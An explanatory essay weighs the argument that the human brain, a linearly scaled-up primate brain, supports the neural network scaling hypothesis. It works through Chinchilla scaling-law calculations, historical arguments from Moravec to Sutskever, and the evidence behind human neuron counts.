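# The scaled-up primate brain as an analogy for the neural network scaling hypothesis

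## What is being compared with what?

The human brain contains about 86 billion nerve cells, roughly as many as we would expect in a monkey or ape brain scaled up to the same weight. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel called it a linearly scaled-up primate brain. Some AI researchers and writers reason by analogy that if evolution got from monkey to human mostly by adding more of the same, engineers might get from a weak artificial neural network to a generally capable one by making it bigger. A generally capable network is competent at many unrelated tasks, including tasks nobody specifically built or trained it for. The scaling hypothesis is the view that simple networks of a suitable design become generally capable once they are large enough and have enough data and computing power.

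### Brains and networks

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse when they excite it strongly enough. The pulse travels along a fibre called the axon to the neuron's synapses, its contact points with other cells. At most synapses, a chemical messenger carries the signal across a narrow gap. Synapses differ in strength, and much of an animal's learning seems to consist of changes in those strengths. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, makes up about four-fifths of the human brain's mass and is heavily involved in perception, memory, language and thought.

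An artificial neural network resembles a brain only in outline. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a new number that depends on the sum. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the units as "loosely inspired" by biological neurons.

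The training data are the examples from which the network learns. For a language model they are mostly text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, which is approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For each token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition to compute the prediction, and working out the corrections takes about four more operations per parameter.

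Neuroscientists usually measure a brain's size in neurons, whose nearest counterpart in a neural network is the unit, while AI developers measure a network's size in parameters, whose nearest counterpart in the brain is the synapse. The little evidence there is suggests that synapses are about equally dense in the brains of different species, and primate brains grow roughly in proportion to their number of neurons, so a primate brain with ten times the neurons should have about ten times the synapses. But in a network where every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, having ten times as many units in each layer means having a hundred times as many weights.

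A larger mismatch is that "scaling" means different things in neuroscience and AI. A neuronal scaling rule relates the mass of a brain to its number of neurons within a group of animals, such as rodents or primates. The rule describes anatomy and doesn't imply anything about how well an animal thinks. A scaling law in AI relates a network's size, data or compute to its performance, measured as prediction error. Neuroscience has no comparable formula that predicts an animal's abilities from its neurons and experience.

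### The strong and the weak hypothesis

The best-known statement of the scaling hypothesis is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen on the language model GPT-3. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. Its design was broadly similar to that of its predecessor, GPT-2, but it had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many. OpenAI trained it only to predict text, yet it could unscramble anagrams, translate and do some arithmetic when given a few examples in its prompt.

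The strong scaling hypothesis, in Branwen's formulation, is that once researchers have a single scalable architecture (a network's kinds of units, how they connect and how they learn) that they can apply fairly uniformly to all sorts of problems, they need only train ever larger versions of it on enough varied data. More sophisticated behaviour will then appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all of the data. Branwen compares this with biology, writing that powerful networks are just enlarged weak ones, much as "human brains look much like scaled-up primate brains".

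Branwen contrasts this with a weak scaling hypothesis, which he attributes to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, though he was writing as an outsider in 2020. On the weak view, researchers must find the right algorithms for each part of intelligence, in effect rebuilding a mammalian brain one module at a time, with modules for abilities such as exploration, long-term memory and modelling the world. They can then scale up each module. Compute matters on this view too, but partly because researchers need it to find the modules.

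The scaled-up primate brain does not obviously favour the strong hypothesis over the weak one. The weak hypothesis, as Branwen describes it, also denies any sharp line between humans and chimpanzees or even rats, and expects a human-level system to be a rat-level system with more of everything. The two views differ on whether the thing that grows is one general learner or a collection of specialised parts. A primate brain has a cortex, a cerebellum (the densely packed structure at the back of the brain) and many smaller parts, all of them far older than humans. The neuron counts would fit a history in which evolution first developed these parts and then enlarged the whole set. The brain supports the strong hypothesis only if most of it uses a single learning procedure, which counting cells cannot establish.

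Branwen argues that a model trained to predict text becomes intelligent because the easy ways to improve its predictions run out. It first learns which letters are common, then spelling, then which words tend to appear together. Its remaining errors involve things like who is still alive in a story, or what happens to ice cream in a freezer. These errors barely affect the score used in training. Branwen estimates that a model that always gets "he" or "she" right scores less than 0.02 bits per character better than one that picks at random, although any reader would notice the difference. If so, a small improvement late in training may bring a large improvement in ability.

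Branwen long found this argument unconvincing. A perfect predictor would have to understand a great deal, but training one might take more text than exists, the model might go on absorbing surface facts forever, or the architecture might be wrong. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because its error had kept falling along the expected curve.

### A scaling law, worked through

That curve came from Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who in 2020 fitted power laws to the error of language models. The exponents are small. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the error in their fit as proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076, so doubling the parameters cuts the error by only about 5 per cent, and halving the error takes about 10,000 times as many parameters. The fit mattered because it held over many orders of magnitude, which let developers predict the error of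 a larger model from the errors of smaller ones.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. One of their three analyses fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures prediction error. It is the average, over all tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the term with D is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B =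 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers had been building models too large for their data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's team would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger, while Hoffmann's team would have increased both equally, by a little over three times. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, attributes the disagreement to Kaplan's team relying on the early part of training runs. Hoffmann's team tested their advice with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher on a wide range of tests. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about the same compute. This result is a problem for arguments from size alone, since Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size.

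The constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published figure and fitted the formula again. The original constants matched the points badly. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of its lead authors confirmed, and the paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which is enough to inflate the data penalty by about 13 per cent at typical sizes. The corrected formula is:

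L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The corrected constants support the main conclusion. They imply that the best use of a compute budget like Chinchilla's is about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the team's other two analyses and with the model they built. The original constants implied about 70, which contradicted both. A later check, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), examined discrepancies of up to 15.2 per cent in the reported model sizes and found that they make no meaningful difference. The constants are still less precise than their decimals suggest, since the standard error on 2085.43 is about 1,293.

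The losses below, calculated from the corrected formula, show the effect of enlarging a model with 7 billion parameters that was trained on 140 billion tokens.

| Change | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10^21 | 2.173 |
| Model ten times larger, same data | 70 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10^22 | 2.073 |
| Model and data each about 3.2 times larger | 22 billion | 443 billion | 5.9 × 10^22 | 2.053 |
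| Model and data each ten times larger | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.974 |

If the data stay fixed, making the model ten times larger cuts the size penalty from 0.1815 to 0.0815 and leaves the data penalty at 0.1746, so the loss falls by 0.10. If the data also grow tenfold, the data penalty drops to 0.0752 and the loss falls by 0.20 in total, at a hundred times the original compute. Even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.992 if it were trained on only 140 billion tokens, which is worse than the 70-billion-parameter model trained on ten times as much data.

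The gains look modest as a share of the total loss, at 5 per cent for the larger model and 9 per cent when the data grow too. As a share of the loss that any model could ever remove, they are 28 and 56 per cent. The typical (geometric average) probability given to the correct token rises from 11.4 per cent to 12.6 and then 13.9, with a ceiling of 16.2. None of these figures measures intelligence, because the formula has no term for ability. The link between loss and ability has to come from elsewhere, such as Branwen's argument about the last errors or direct tests of what the models can do.

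All this describes the idea as it stood when scaling meant a larger model and a longer first round of training. Researchers still use and extend such laws. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026), for example, extends them to the whole course of a training run and to some test scores. But according to Bengio and colleagues, since early 2025 more of the progress has come from further training after the first round and from extra computation while a model is answering.

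### The argument in four steps

Written out, the argument from the primate brain to AI runs as follows.

1. The human brain is a primate brain with more neurons.
2. The extra neurons are the main cause of human intelligence.
3. Artificial networks resemble brains in the respects that made this work.
4. So scaling up artificial networks will yield general capability.

The claim that the human brain is an enlarged primate brain is an induction from measurements. Researchers fit a rule to other primates, use it to predict how many neurons a brain of human weight should have, and compare the prediction with the human brain's actual count. Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) reports a match for the whole brain, and for the cortex and cerebellum separately. Data from more species or better counts could overturn the claim. Even if it is true, it could matter less than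 it seems to, because two brains with the expected number of cells might be wired quite differently.

The claim that the extra neurons *caused* human intelligence is an inference to the best explanation, and a riskier one. Herculano-Houzel writes cautiously that human abilities "might be accounted for simply by the total number of neurons". Her grounds are that absolute brain size is the best predictor of cognitive ability among primates, that brain size tracks the number of neurons, and that humans have the most neurons of any primate. But she is applying a correlation across species to a single lineage in which much else changed. Human childhood became longer, connections in the brain changed, and people began to learn from what earlier generations had worked out. Even if the neuron count is exactly what the primate rule predicts, one of these other changes could still be the main cause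 of human intelligence.

The third step is the analogy itself, which supports a conclusion about artificial networks only if they share whatever made additional neurons useful in brains. Differences such as the brain's wetness and slowness matter only if they were part of the cause. If more neurons helped because they gave a general learning procedure more capacity, then an artificial network also needs a general learning procedure, and its capacity has to grow with its parameters. If they helped only because human children grow up among teachers, the network needs some equivalent of teachers. Lists of similarities and differences between brains and networks therefore settle little until someone specifies which explanation they have in mind.

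The conclusion extrapolates to networks larger than any yet trained, and from lower prediction error to competence at unrelated tasks. It is also vague, because "large enough" doesn't specify a size, so any failure can be attributed to the network being too small. A scaling law helps by predicting the loss at a given size, but it doesn't predict competence at unrelated tasks. Reaching that size also requires data and compute that someone must be able to pay for.

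The argument can fail at any of these steps. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 41 per cent chance. The scaling hypothesis could be true even if this argument fails, since it doesn't depend on the human brain resembling a monkey's. Engineers can test it directly by building larger networks. Branwen's confidence in 2020 came mainly from what GPT-3 had done, and the remark about primate brains takes up half a sentence in a long essay.

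## Who has made the argument, and in what forms?

The comparison between bigger brains and more powerful machines is older than the neuron counts, and its first version wasn't specific to primates.

### Raw power

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Hans Moravec, then a young roboticist at Stanford, argued that AI was progressing slowly because its computers were about a million times too weak. He began by noting that intelligence evolved separately in vertebrates and in cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives), whose last common ancestor had only a simple net of nerves. He described a film in which an octopus, after several failed attempts, uncorks a fishbowl to reach a lobster. He also wrote that most birds beat every mammal except the higher primates at certain learning tests, using parts of the forebrain that he took to be absent in mammals. He reasoned that if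 blind evolution had produced intelligence several times with different equipment, engineers could expect to produce it too.

Moravec tied these abilities to brain size. He thought a thousand neurons were enough for a slug, a million for a bee and a billion for eyes that form images, while animals near human intelligence had about a hundred billion. The crows he considered clever don't fit this scale, since a crow's brain weighs around ten grams and has far fewer than a hundred billion neurons. He put an elephant's brain at six times the size of a human's and a killer whale's at seven times (modern estimates are lower). He accepted that humans were therefore probably not the most intelligent animals individually, and that they owed their dominance to culture. Supporters of the analogy could later avoid that conclusion by counting neurons, because a gram of brain contains different numbers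 of neurons in different groups of animals.

He also explained why computing power could substitute for clever design, comparing it to flight: "With enough power anything will fly." Suppose a design has 30 parts, with two options for each. Testing every combination takes about a billion trials, while building it as three sub-assemblies of ten parts and testing each one separately takes about 3,000. The result will usually waste parts, because nobody has checked how choices in different sub-assemblies interact, but it is ready far sooner. Moravec thought evolution and engineering both work like this, so designers with hardware to spare can begin with crude solutions and refine them later.

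To work out how much computing power AI needed, Moravec assumed that the human nervous system has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing once a millisecond. That comes to 40 trillion bits per second, against at most 27 million for the PDP-10, a typical computer at a large AI laboratory. He also estimated the gap from the visual system and got a factor of 1.6 million, or about 100,000 if a computer could skip some of the work. The price of computing was falling tenfold every five years and he expected it to fall faster soon, so he predicted that within ten years a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a human brain.

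This calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. A few pages earlier, Moravec had said that near-human animals have a hundred billion neurons. He also left out synapses. A neuron has at least a thousand of them, so counting synapses instead would have raised the requirement a thousandfold. If the price of computing falls tenfold every five years, that change alone adds fifteen years to the forecast. The forecast did fail, and in *The Universal Robot* (1991) Moravec compared the best robots of the day to the simpler invertebrates and hoped for reptile-like ones after another thousandfold increase in computing power. He estimated the human requirement again in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen credits Moravec with curves that predicted insect-level systems in the 2010s and the first sub-human ones in the 2020s, and thought in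 2020 that these dates were holding up.

An objection came within three weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note filed under the initials of John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory and presumably wrote it. McCarthy agreed that the shortest path to AI might include a million times more power, but doubted that the field's ideas would suffice even with a billion times more. He called the claim that brute-force methods existed for most AI problems "simply false". By Moravec's own numbers, he argued, a PDP-10 could do everything that human vision does to a single picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he had a brute-force method for vision, he could run it slowly and show that it worked.

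### One learning algorithm

One candidate for the missing method came from neuroscience. The cortex may run one general learning procedure everywhere, and its areas may do different jobs mainly because they receive different signals. Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) traces the idea to the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle, who found a simple, uniform architecture across the cortex. The computer entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins popularized it in *On Intelligence* (2004).

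Hawkins's main example was a ferret experiment that Sharma and colleagues published in 2000. They redirected the nerve pathways from the animals' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. The auditory cortex developed the edge-detecting cells typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see, although less well than with a normal visual cortex. Cannell adds blind people who have learned to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in cortex that sighted people use for vision.

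Cannell contrasts this "universal learning hypothesis" with evolved modularity, the view that the mind is a collection of specialised programs that evolution encoded in the genome for tasks such as recognising faces or choosing mates. On the universal view, the genome supplies a learning procedure, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and the brain learns the rest from experience. Cannell's best argument for this view is that the genome is too small to specify every connection in a large brain. Genes can do so in an animal with a thousand neurons or fewer, but for billions of neurons they have to specify a pattern and repeat it. A large area of cortex may therefore need no more genetic instructions than a small one, which would make the cortex easy for evolution to enlarge.

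Still, Cannell concedes that anatomists have long found the same functions in the same places, which looks more like modularity. Damage to a particular area can leave someone unable to recognise faces, often permanently, and many newborn mammals can walk within hours, before they have had time to learn much. A uniform cortex would not by itself explain human intelligence, because ferrets evidently have a flexible cortex too. If mammals share the learning procedure, something else must separate people from ferrets, and the obvious candidate is the amount of cortex.

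Branwen's comparison between neural networks and "scaled-up primate brains" depends on the idea that the brain's architecture applies fairly uniformly to different problems. He cites Cannell and Hawkins for this in the preceding sentence, which defines the strong scaling hypothesis. He also argues that chimpanzees manage most everyday activities about as well as people do, with a brain that uses much less energy. He suggests that a larger brain may be worth the extra energy because of rare choices in which a single mistake can be fatal. He offers this only as a "perhaps", but it matches his view that the last small improvements in a language model's predictions are the ones that need intelligence.

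### The brute force story

Carl Shulman, a researcher associated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a much fuller version in June 2023, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He began with the argument he would have made in the 2000s, before neural networks took over the field. Evolution produced brains through an enormous search, so a search on that scale is enough, which puts a rough upper limit on how hard building intelligence can be. The argument could fail if evolution got lucky. Even if intelligence arises on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who wonders about it must live on one of those planets, so our own existence tells us little about the odds. Shulman thought this a minor problem because octopuses became sophisticated separately, and engineers can skip the earliest steps, such as the origin of cells.

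Patel replied that octopuses stopped well short of human intelligence, so perhaps the hard step lies between them and us. Shulman cited Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts as evidence against a hidden hard step late in evolution. He said that the human brain looks structurally similar to other primate brains, and that a "brute force story" can explain much of what sets people apart. Humans have brains more than three times as large as chimpanzees' and a longer childhood, which he likened to a longer training run.

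Shulman argues that other animals didn't evolve large brains too, despite the advantages of size, because large brains need a lot of resources. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, which might do more good elsewhere during a famine or an epidemic, and a small animal will probably die before the benefits of a large brain make up for the resources it used. Human ancestors entered a niche in which language, tools and teaching made brains more valuable, and each increase in brainpower strengthened the niche. Patel applied this to AI, arguing that predators and hunger don't limit a neural network, so what stopped other animals from evolving larger brains needn't stop engineers from building larger networks.

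But another of Shulman's calculations fits the brute force story badly. To explain why evolution hasn't made people cleverer still, he noted that brain size and cognitive ability correlate at only about 0.25 to 0.3 among living humans. He estimated that doubling a brain would increase its size by about eight standard deviations, and so add about two standard deviations of ability. By the same arithmetic, the threefold difference between chimpanzee and human brains would add about three. Yet people three standard deviations below the human average can usually still talk, which no chimpanzee can do. So either the correlation among humans greatly understates the effect of large differences in size, or much of the gap has some other source. The first is quite possible, since comparing people whose brains differ by 10 per cent or so provides poor evidence about doubling or tripling. But Shulman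 also lists other human peculiarities, including an unusual urge to copy other people and teaching from them, neither of which is a matter of brute force.

### A design that scales

Patel returned to the subject that December in *Will scaling work?*, an essay in the form of a debate between two characters, Believer and Skeptic. Believer makes the argument about primates in an appendix, and Skeptic never answers it. Patel introduces the appendix by admitting that he doesn't understand its topics well enough to know what they imply for scaling.

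Believer is responding to a weakness of language models called the reversal curse. A model might correctly name Tom Cruise's mother but, when given her name, fail to name her son. Believer argues that chimpanzees' thinking surely has more embarrassing gaps, and that these don't prove primate brains had a limit that "3x scale plus some finetuning" couldn't overcome. Finetuning means further training of a finished model, often on narrower material. In the biological half of the comparison, it seems to cover every change in the human lineage apart from brain size, which is a lot to mention so briefly.

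Believer then makes a new claim, that primates may have evolved a brain architecture that scales unusually well. The human brain fits the primate pattern, whereas among rodents and insectivores (the group that includes shrews and moles), species with bigger brains have far fewer neurons than expected for their brain mass. Similarly, the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, improves more with scale than the recurrent networks it replaced. Primates also benefited from each small gain in intelligence, because they had binocular vision, hands that could use tools, and intelligent companions to keep track of.

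This is more specific than Moravec's argument and partly conflicts with it. Moravec drew confidence from the variety of brains that had become intelligent, while Believer's argument depends on one kind of brain being special.

The comparison with transformers also conflates two measurements. The primate advantage that Believer cites is in neurons per gram of brain, while the transformer's advantage is in prediction error for a given number of parameters or amount of compute. A closer engineering parallel to the primate brain would be a way of packing more units into a chip without changing what any of them can learn. That could still matter a great deal, because it would make larger networks practical. Branwen thinks the transformer's advantage is also mostly efficiency, and that recurrent networks would probably have worked too, given enough compute. But in that case, primates evolved only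 a more efficient way to build a large brain.

### A different slope

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, used the evolution of the brain for nearly the opposite purpose. On 13 December 2024, he was in Vancouver at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to accept an award for a paper on machine translation he had co-written ten years earlier, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (2024). He told the audience that pre-training, the first long round of training on text, would end because there is only one internet to train on, and then he showed a graph.

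The graph Sutskever showed plotted brain mass against body mass. According to a transcript of the talk in *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, a post on a Chinese programming site, he said that mammals in general lie along a line and that non-human primates follow "basically the same thing". The hominids, by which he meant extinct relatives of humans such as Neanderthals and *Homo habilis*, follow a steeper line. He called this "a precedent", a case of "biology figuring out some kind of different scaling". A second transcript, in *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*, has the same words. Sutskever added that AI developers had so far scaled only the first thing they had worked out how to scale.

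Lines like these come from a power law:

brain mass = a × (body mass)^b

When both axes are logarithmic, this is a straight line with slope b. Doubling the body's mass multiplies the brain's mass by 2^b. If b is 0.75, a figure often given for mammals, the brain becomes 1.7 times as heavy. If b is 1.6, it becomes three times as heavy. If brains tripled while bodies stayed nearly the same size, the line would be almost vertical. The steepness of the hominid line therefore depends on how much both bodies and brains grew. Also, most of the mammal points are separate living species, while the hominid points are close relatives and ancestors from a few million years of one family's history.

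More importantly, neither axis of Sutskever's graph measures ability. A scaling law in AI has prediction error on one axis, but his graph only relates brain size to body size. It shows that hominids came to devote much more of their bodies to brain, but not how much ability they gained from each extra gram. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a chart of companies' spending on training against their total revenue. If a few companies began to spend a larger share, the line would bend upwards even if they were all training the same kind of network.

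The graph is therefore compatible with the neuron counts. Human ancestors could leave the usual line for brain mass against body mass while staying on the primate line for neurons against brain mass, and Herculano-Houzel's account implies that they did. But people in AI have drawn conflicting lessons from the two graphs. Believer takes the graph of neurons against brain mass to show an old design growing larger, and concludes that developers should keep going. Sutskever sees a break with the past in the graph of brain against body, which suggests to him that developers can find something new to scale. The brain-body graph can't show which of them is right, because a lineage that simply grew more of the same brain would produce the same steep line.

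Sutskever claimed only that a different kind of scaling is possible, but others went further. The blog post *An observation on self-play* interprets the slide as implying that nature and machine learning both have several scaling laws, and that AI researchers have so far identified only the first one for machine learning. Sutskever described the change more sharply in a November 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, as a move from an "age of scaling" to an "age of research". His main complaint there, that models generalise far worse than people do, does not depend on the comparison with hominids.

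The Vancouver talk also included an older, separate argument from the brain. Neurons are slow, so in a fraction of a second a signal can pass through only a few of them in sequence. Sutskever reasoned that if artificial neurons are similar enough to real ones, a large network with ten layers can do anything a person can do in that time, because one could copy the person's connections into it. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* objects that this treats an artificial neuron as computationally equivalent to a biological one. In the talk, Sutskever assumed only that the two are "not too different", but copying connections one for one does seem to require near-equivalence. Even if the argument works, it shows only that suitable settings for the network exist. Training still has to find them, and Sutskever acknowledged that the brain is better at reconfiguring itself than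 current learning algorithms are.

### What each version needs

These arguments fall into four types, and several of their authors rely on more than one.

| Version | What it claims | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Evolution produced intelligence from physical parts, so engineers can too | Evolution didn't depend on extraordinary luck, and engineers can find a working method with a search they can afford |
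| Scalable design | Primates hit on an architecture that keeps paying off as it grows, and AI has one too | Larger primate brains gain ability as well as neurons, and artificial networks share whatever causes the gain |
| Compute accounting | Human intelligence comes mostly from a larger brain and more time to learn, so AI needs comparable amounts of compute | Size and learning time are the main inputs, and there is a usable rate for converting neurons and years into computer operations |
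| New slope | Hominids began to scale in a different way, so AI can as well | The steeper line reflects a change in what brains could do, and AI has some second quantity that developers can scale |

The existence proof is the safest form of the argument and has the weakest conclusion. It would still hold if human brains turned out to be nothing like other primates', and someone who thinks AI needs a dozen separate modules can accept it without changing their mind. It does little to show that making today's networks larger will work, as McCarthy saw in 1976.

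Mistakes in estimating compute often change only the predicted date. Including the synapses Moravec left out would have delayed his forecast by fifteen years, based on his own curve of computing prices, but he could have kept all his other beliefs. This version of the argument fails outright only if people also depended on something that compute can't provide. Teaching is a possible example, since a network can't learn what isn't in its training data, however long it trains.

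The new slope argument is currently the weakest because its evidence includes no measure of ability. A curve of performance against brain size would support it if hominids improved faster per gram than other primates, but extinct hominids can't be tested.

Of the four forms, the scalable design depends most on the neuron counts. It holds only if primates differ from other mammals in how their brains grow and humans follow the primate rule. If human brains turned out to have many more or many fewer neurons than the rule predicts, Believer would lose the main evidence for its argument, while Moravec's argument could stand almost unchanged.

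## Does the human brain follow the primate pattern?

Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent developed a method for estimating the number of neurons in a brain. Researchers cut the brain into regions and break each one down into a liquid in which the cells' nuclei float freely. They count the nuclei in small samples, stain them for a protein that most neurons contain and other brain cells lack, and use the results to estimate the number of neurons in the whole region. Using this method, researchers found that brains scale differently in different groups of mammals.

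### Rodent brains and primate brains

Her neuronal scaling rules have the form

brain mass = k × (number of neurons)^b

where k and b are constants for a given group of animals. For rodents b is 1.550, so a rodent brain with ten times the neurons is about 35 times heavier. For primates b is 1.056, and ten times the neurons makes a brain only about 11 times heavier. These multiples are sensitive to the exponents. Rounding them to 1.6 and 1.1 would give 40 and 13.

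The difference comes from the size of the neurons. As rodent brains gain neurons, the average neuron (including all its fibres) gets bigger, so fewer fit into a gram. In primates, it hardly grows. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) compares 41 species from six groups of mammals. In the cortex, a single exponent of about 1.69 relates mass to the number of neurons in every group except the primates, whose exponent is about 1.09. Because distantly related groups share the steeper scaling, the paper infers that early mammals had it too and that the ancestors of primates diverged from it.

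This supports the claim by Believer, the character in Patel's essay, that primates have an unusual way of building large brains. But Believer was only partly right to group insectivores with rodents. The insectivore cortex does gain mass faster than it gains neurons, with an exponent of 1.52, but the exponent for the whole brain is 1.016, slightly lower than the primate one. Most of a mammal's neurons are in the cerebellum, and the insectivore cerebellum adds neurons with as little extra mass as a primate's does.

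We can use the rules to predict how many neurons a human-sized brain should have. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams and has 3.7 billion neurons. A 1.5-kilogram brain is 29 times heavier, so by the primate rule it should have about 24 times as many neurons (29^(1/1.056)), or 89 billion. The capybara, a rodent, has a heavier brain, at 75 grams, but only 1.6 billion neurons. Scaling its brain up to 1.5 kilograms by the rodent rule gives just 11 billion neurons.

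Herculano-Houzel fitted her rules to all the rodents she had counted and to all the primates except humans. Her predictions are close to these rough ones:

| | Rodent rule | Primate rule | Human brain, as counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 1,500 g | 1,500 g | 1,508 g |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Mass of the cortex | 1,154 g | 1,412 g | 1,233 g |
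| Neurons in the cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Mass of the cerebellum | 133 g | 121 g | 154 g |
| Neurons in the cerebellum | 10 billion | 61 billion | 69 billion |

The human brain has 8 per cent fewer neurons than the primate rule predicts, and seven times as many as the rodent rule predicts. But the total is close to the primate prediction mostly because of the cerebellum, which has 80 per cent of the brain's neurons in a tenth of its mass. The cortex has 36 per cent fewer neurons than predicted, partly because it is lighter than the primate rule predicts for a brain of this size. Even for a cortex of its actual mass, the rule predicts about 22 billion neurons, and the human cortex has over a quarter fewer. Herculano-Houzel calls this "slightly below expectations", which seems to understate the gap.

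However, the predictions are imprecise. The predicted primate cortex and cerebellum together weigh 1,533 grams, which is more than the whole brain. This can happen because she fitted a separate rule to each part and extended the rules to a brain many times larger than a monkey's. The whole-brain prediction is also imprecise because it relies on the same kind of extrapolation. If the primate exponent were 1.1 instead of 1.056, the calculation from the capuchin would give 79 billion neurons instead of 89 billion.

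### How good are the counts?

The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from the brains of four men, aged 50 to 71. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, used the published average and spread to work out the individual counts, which were about 79, 80, 90 and 95 billion. With so few brains, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the male average runs from 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain study Goriely could find, by Lent's group, used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84. It gave an average of 67 billion and an interval of 61 to 73 billion, so the two intervals meet only at about 73 billion.

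Goriely concluded that nobody knows how many neurons the human brain has. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the usual figure and stressed how hard it is to study human brains after death, though he too recommended using such estimates cautiously. Herculano-Houzel cites earlier estimates, made by other methods, of 21 to 26 billion neurons for the cortex and 101 billion for the cerebellum, which would put the total above 120 billion.

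The evidence is good enough to show that humans have a primate kind of brain, but not to detect a 10 or 20 per cent departure from the primate rule. The women's brains were lighter than the men's, at 1,291 grams on average, and their neuron count was 17 per cent below the roughly 81 billion that the rule predicts for that mass. At the other extreme, 120 billion neurons would be about 30 per cent more than the rule predicts for a 1.5-kilogram brain. These are large errors for anyone who wants an exact number, but even the lowest count is about six times what the rodent rule predicts.

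The figures for great apes are weaker because they are mostly predictions. In *In the Light of Evolution*, Herculano-Houzel puts the chimpanzee at 28 billion neurons and the gorilla at 33 billion. She estimates that humans have 60 billion more than an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain, which implies about 26 billion for that ancestor. Her team did count cells in the cerebellums of some orangutans and one gorilla, and the counts correctly predicted the sizes of the cerebellum and cortex, which is some evidence that apes follow the primate rule. But the claim that humans have about three times as many neurons as other apes is mostly inferred from our brains being about three times as heavy.

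Her estimates for extinct hominins (the species more closely related to us than to chimpanzees) also can't show whether those species followed the primate rule, because she assumed the rule when calculating them from the volume of fossil skulls. The estimates rise from 27–35 billion neurons in *Australopithecus* and its relative *Paranthropus* to 62 billion in *Homo erectus* and 76–90 billion in Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*.

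### Is the human brain too big for its body?

Biologists have long thought the human brain exceptional because of its size relative to the body. It is about seven times as heavy as expected for a mammal of our weight, and about three times as heavy as expected for a monkey or ape of our weight. Gorillas can weigh much more than people, but their brains are only about a third as large.

Herculano-Houzel argues that humans have the brain expected of a primate of our weight, while the great apes, especially gorillas, evolved oversized bodies. When her team compared humans with a sample of primates that contained no great apes, the human brain was within 10 per cent of the mass expected for the human body. A species can evolve a larger body without a much larger brain by growing more late in development, when its brain has nearly finished growing.

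She also suggests a reason why apes didn't evolve larger brains. Her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* estimates that a brain uses about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons, so the 60 billion neurons that humans gained would need an extra 360 kilocalories a day. An ape that already spends much of its day eating leaves and fruit to maintain a huge body may not be able to find that much more food.

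Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, objected to how her team arrived at the 10 per cent figure. An ordinary regression treats each species as independent evidence, but related species resemble one another partly because they inherited the same traits. Ten species of macaque therefore provide less evidence than ten primate species from different branches of the family tree. The regression also included humans, and a species at the extreme end of the data pulls the line towards itself, which makes it look more ordinary than it is.

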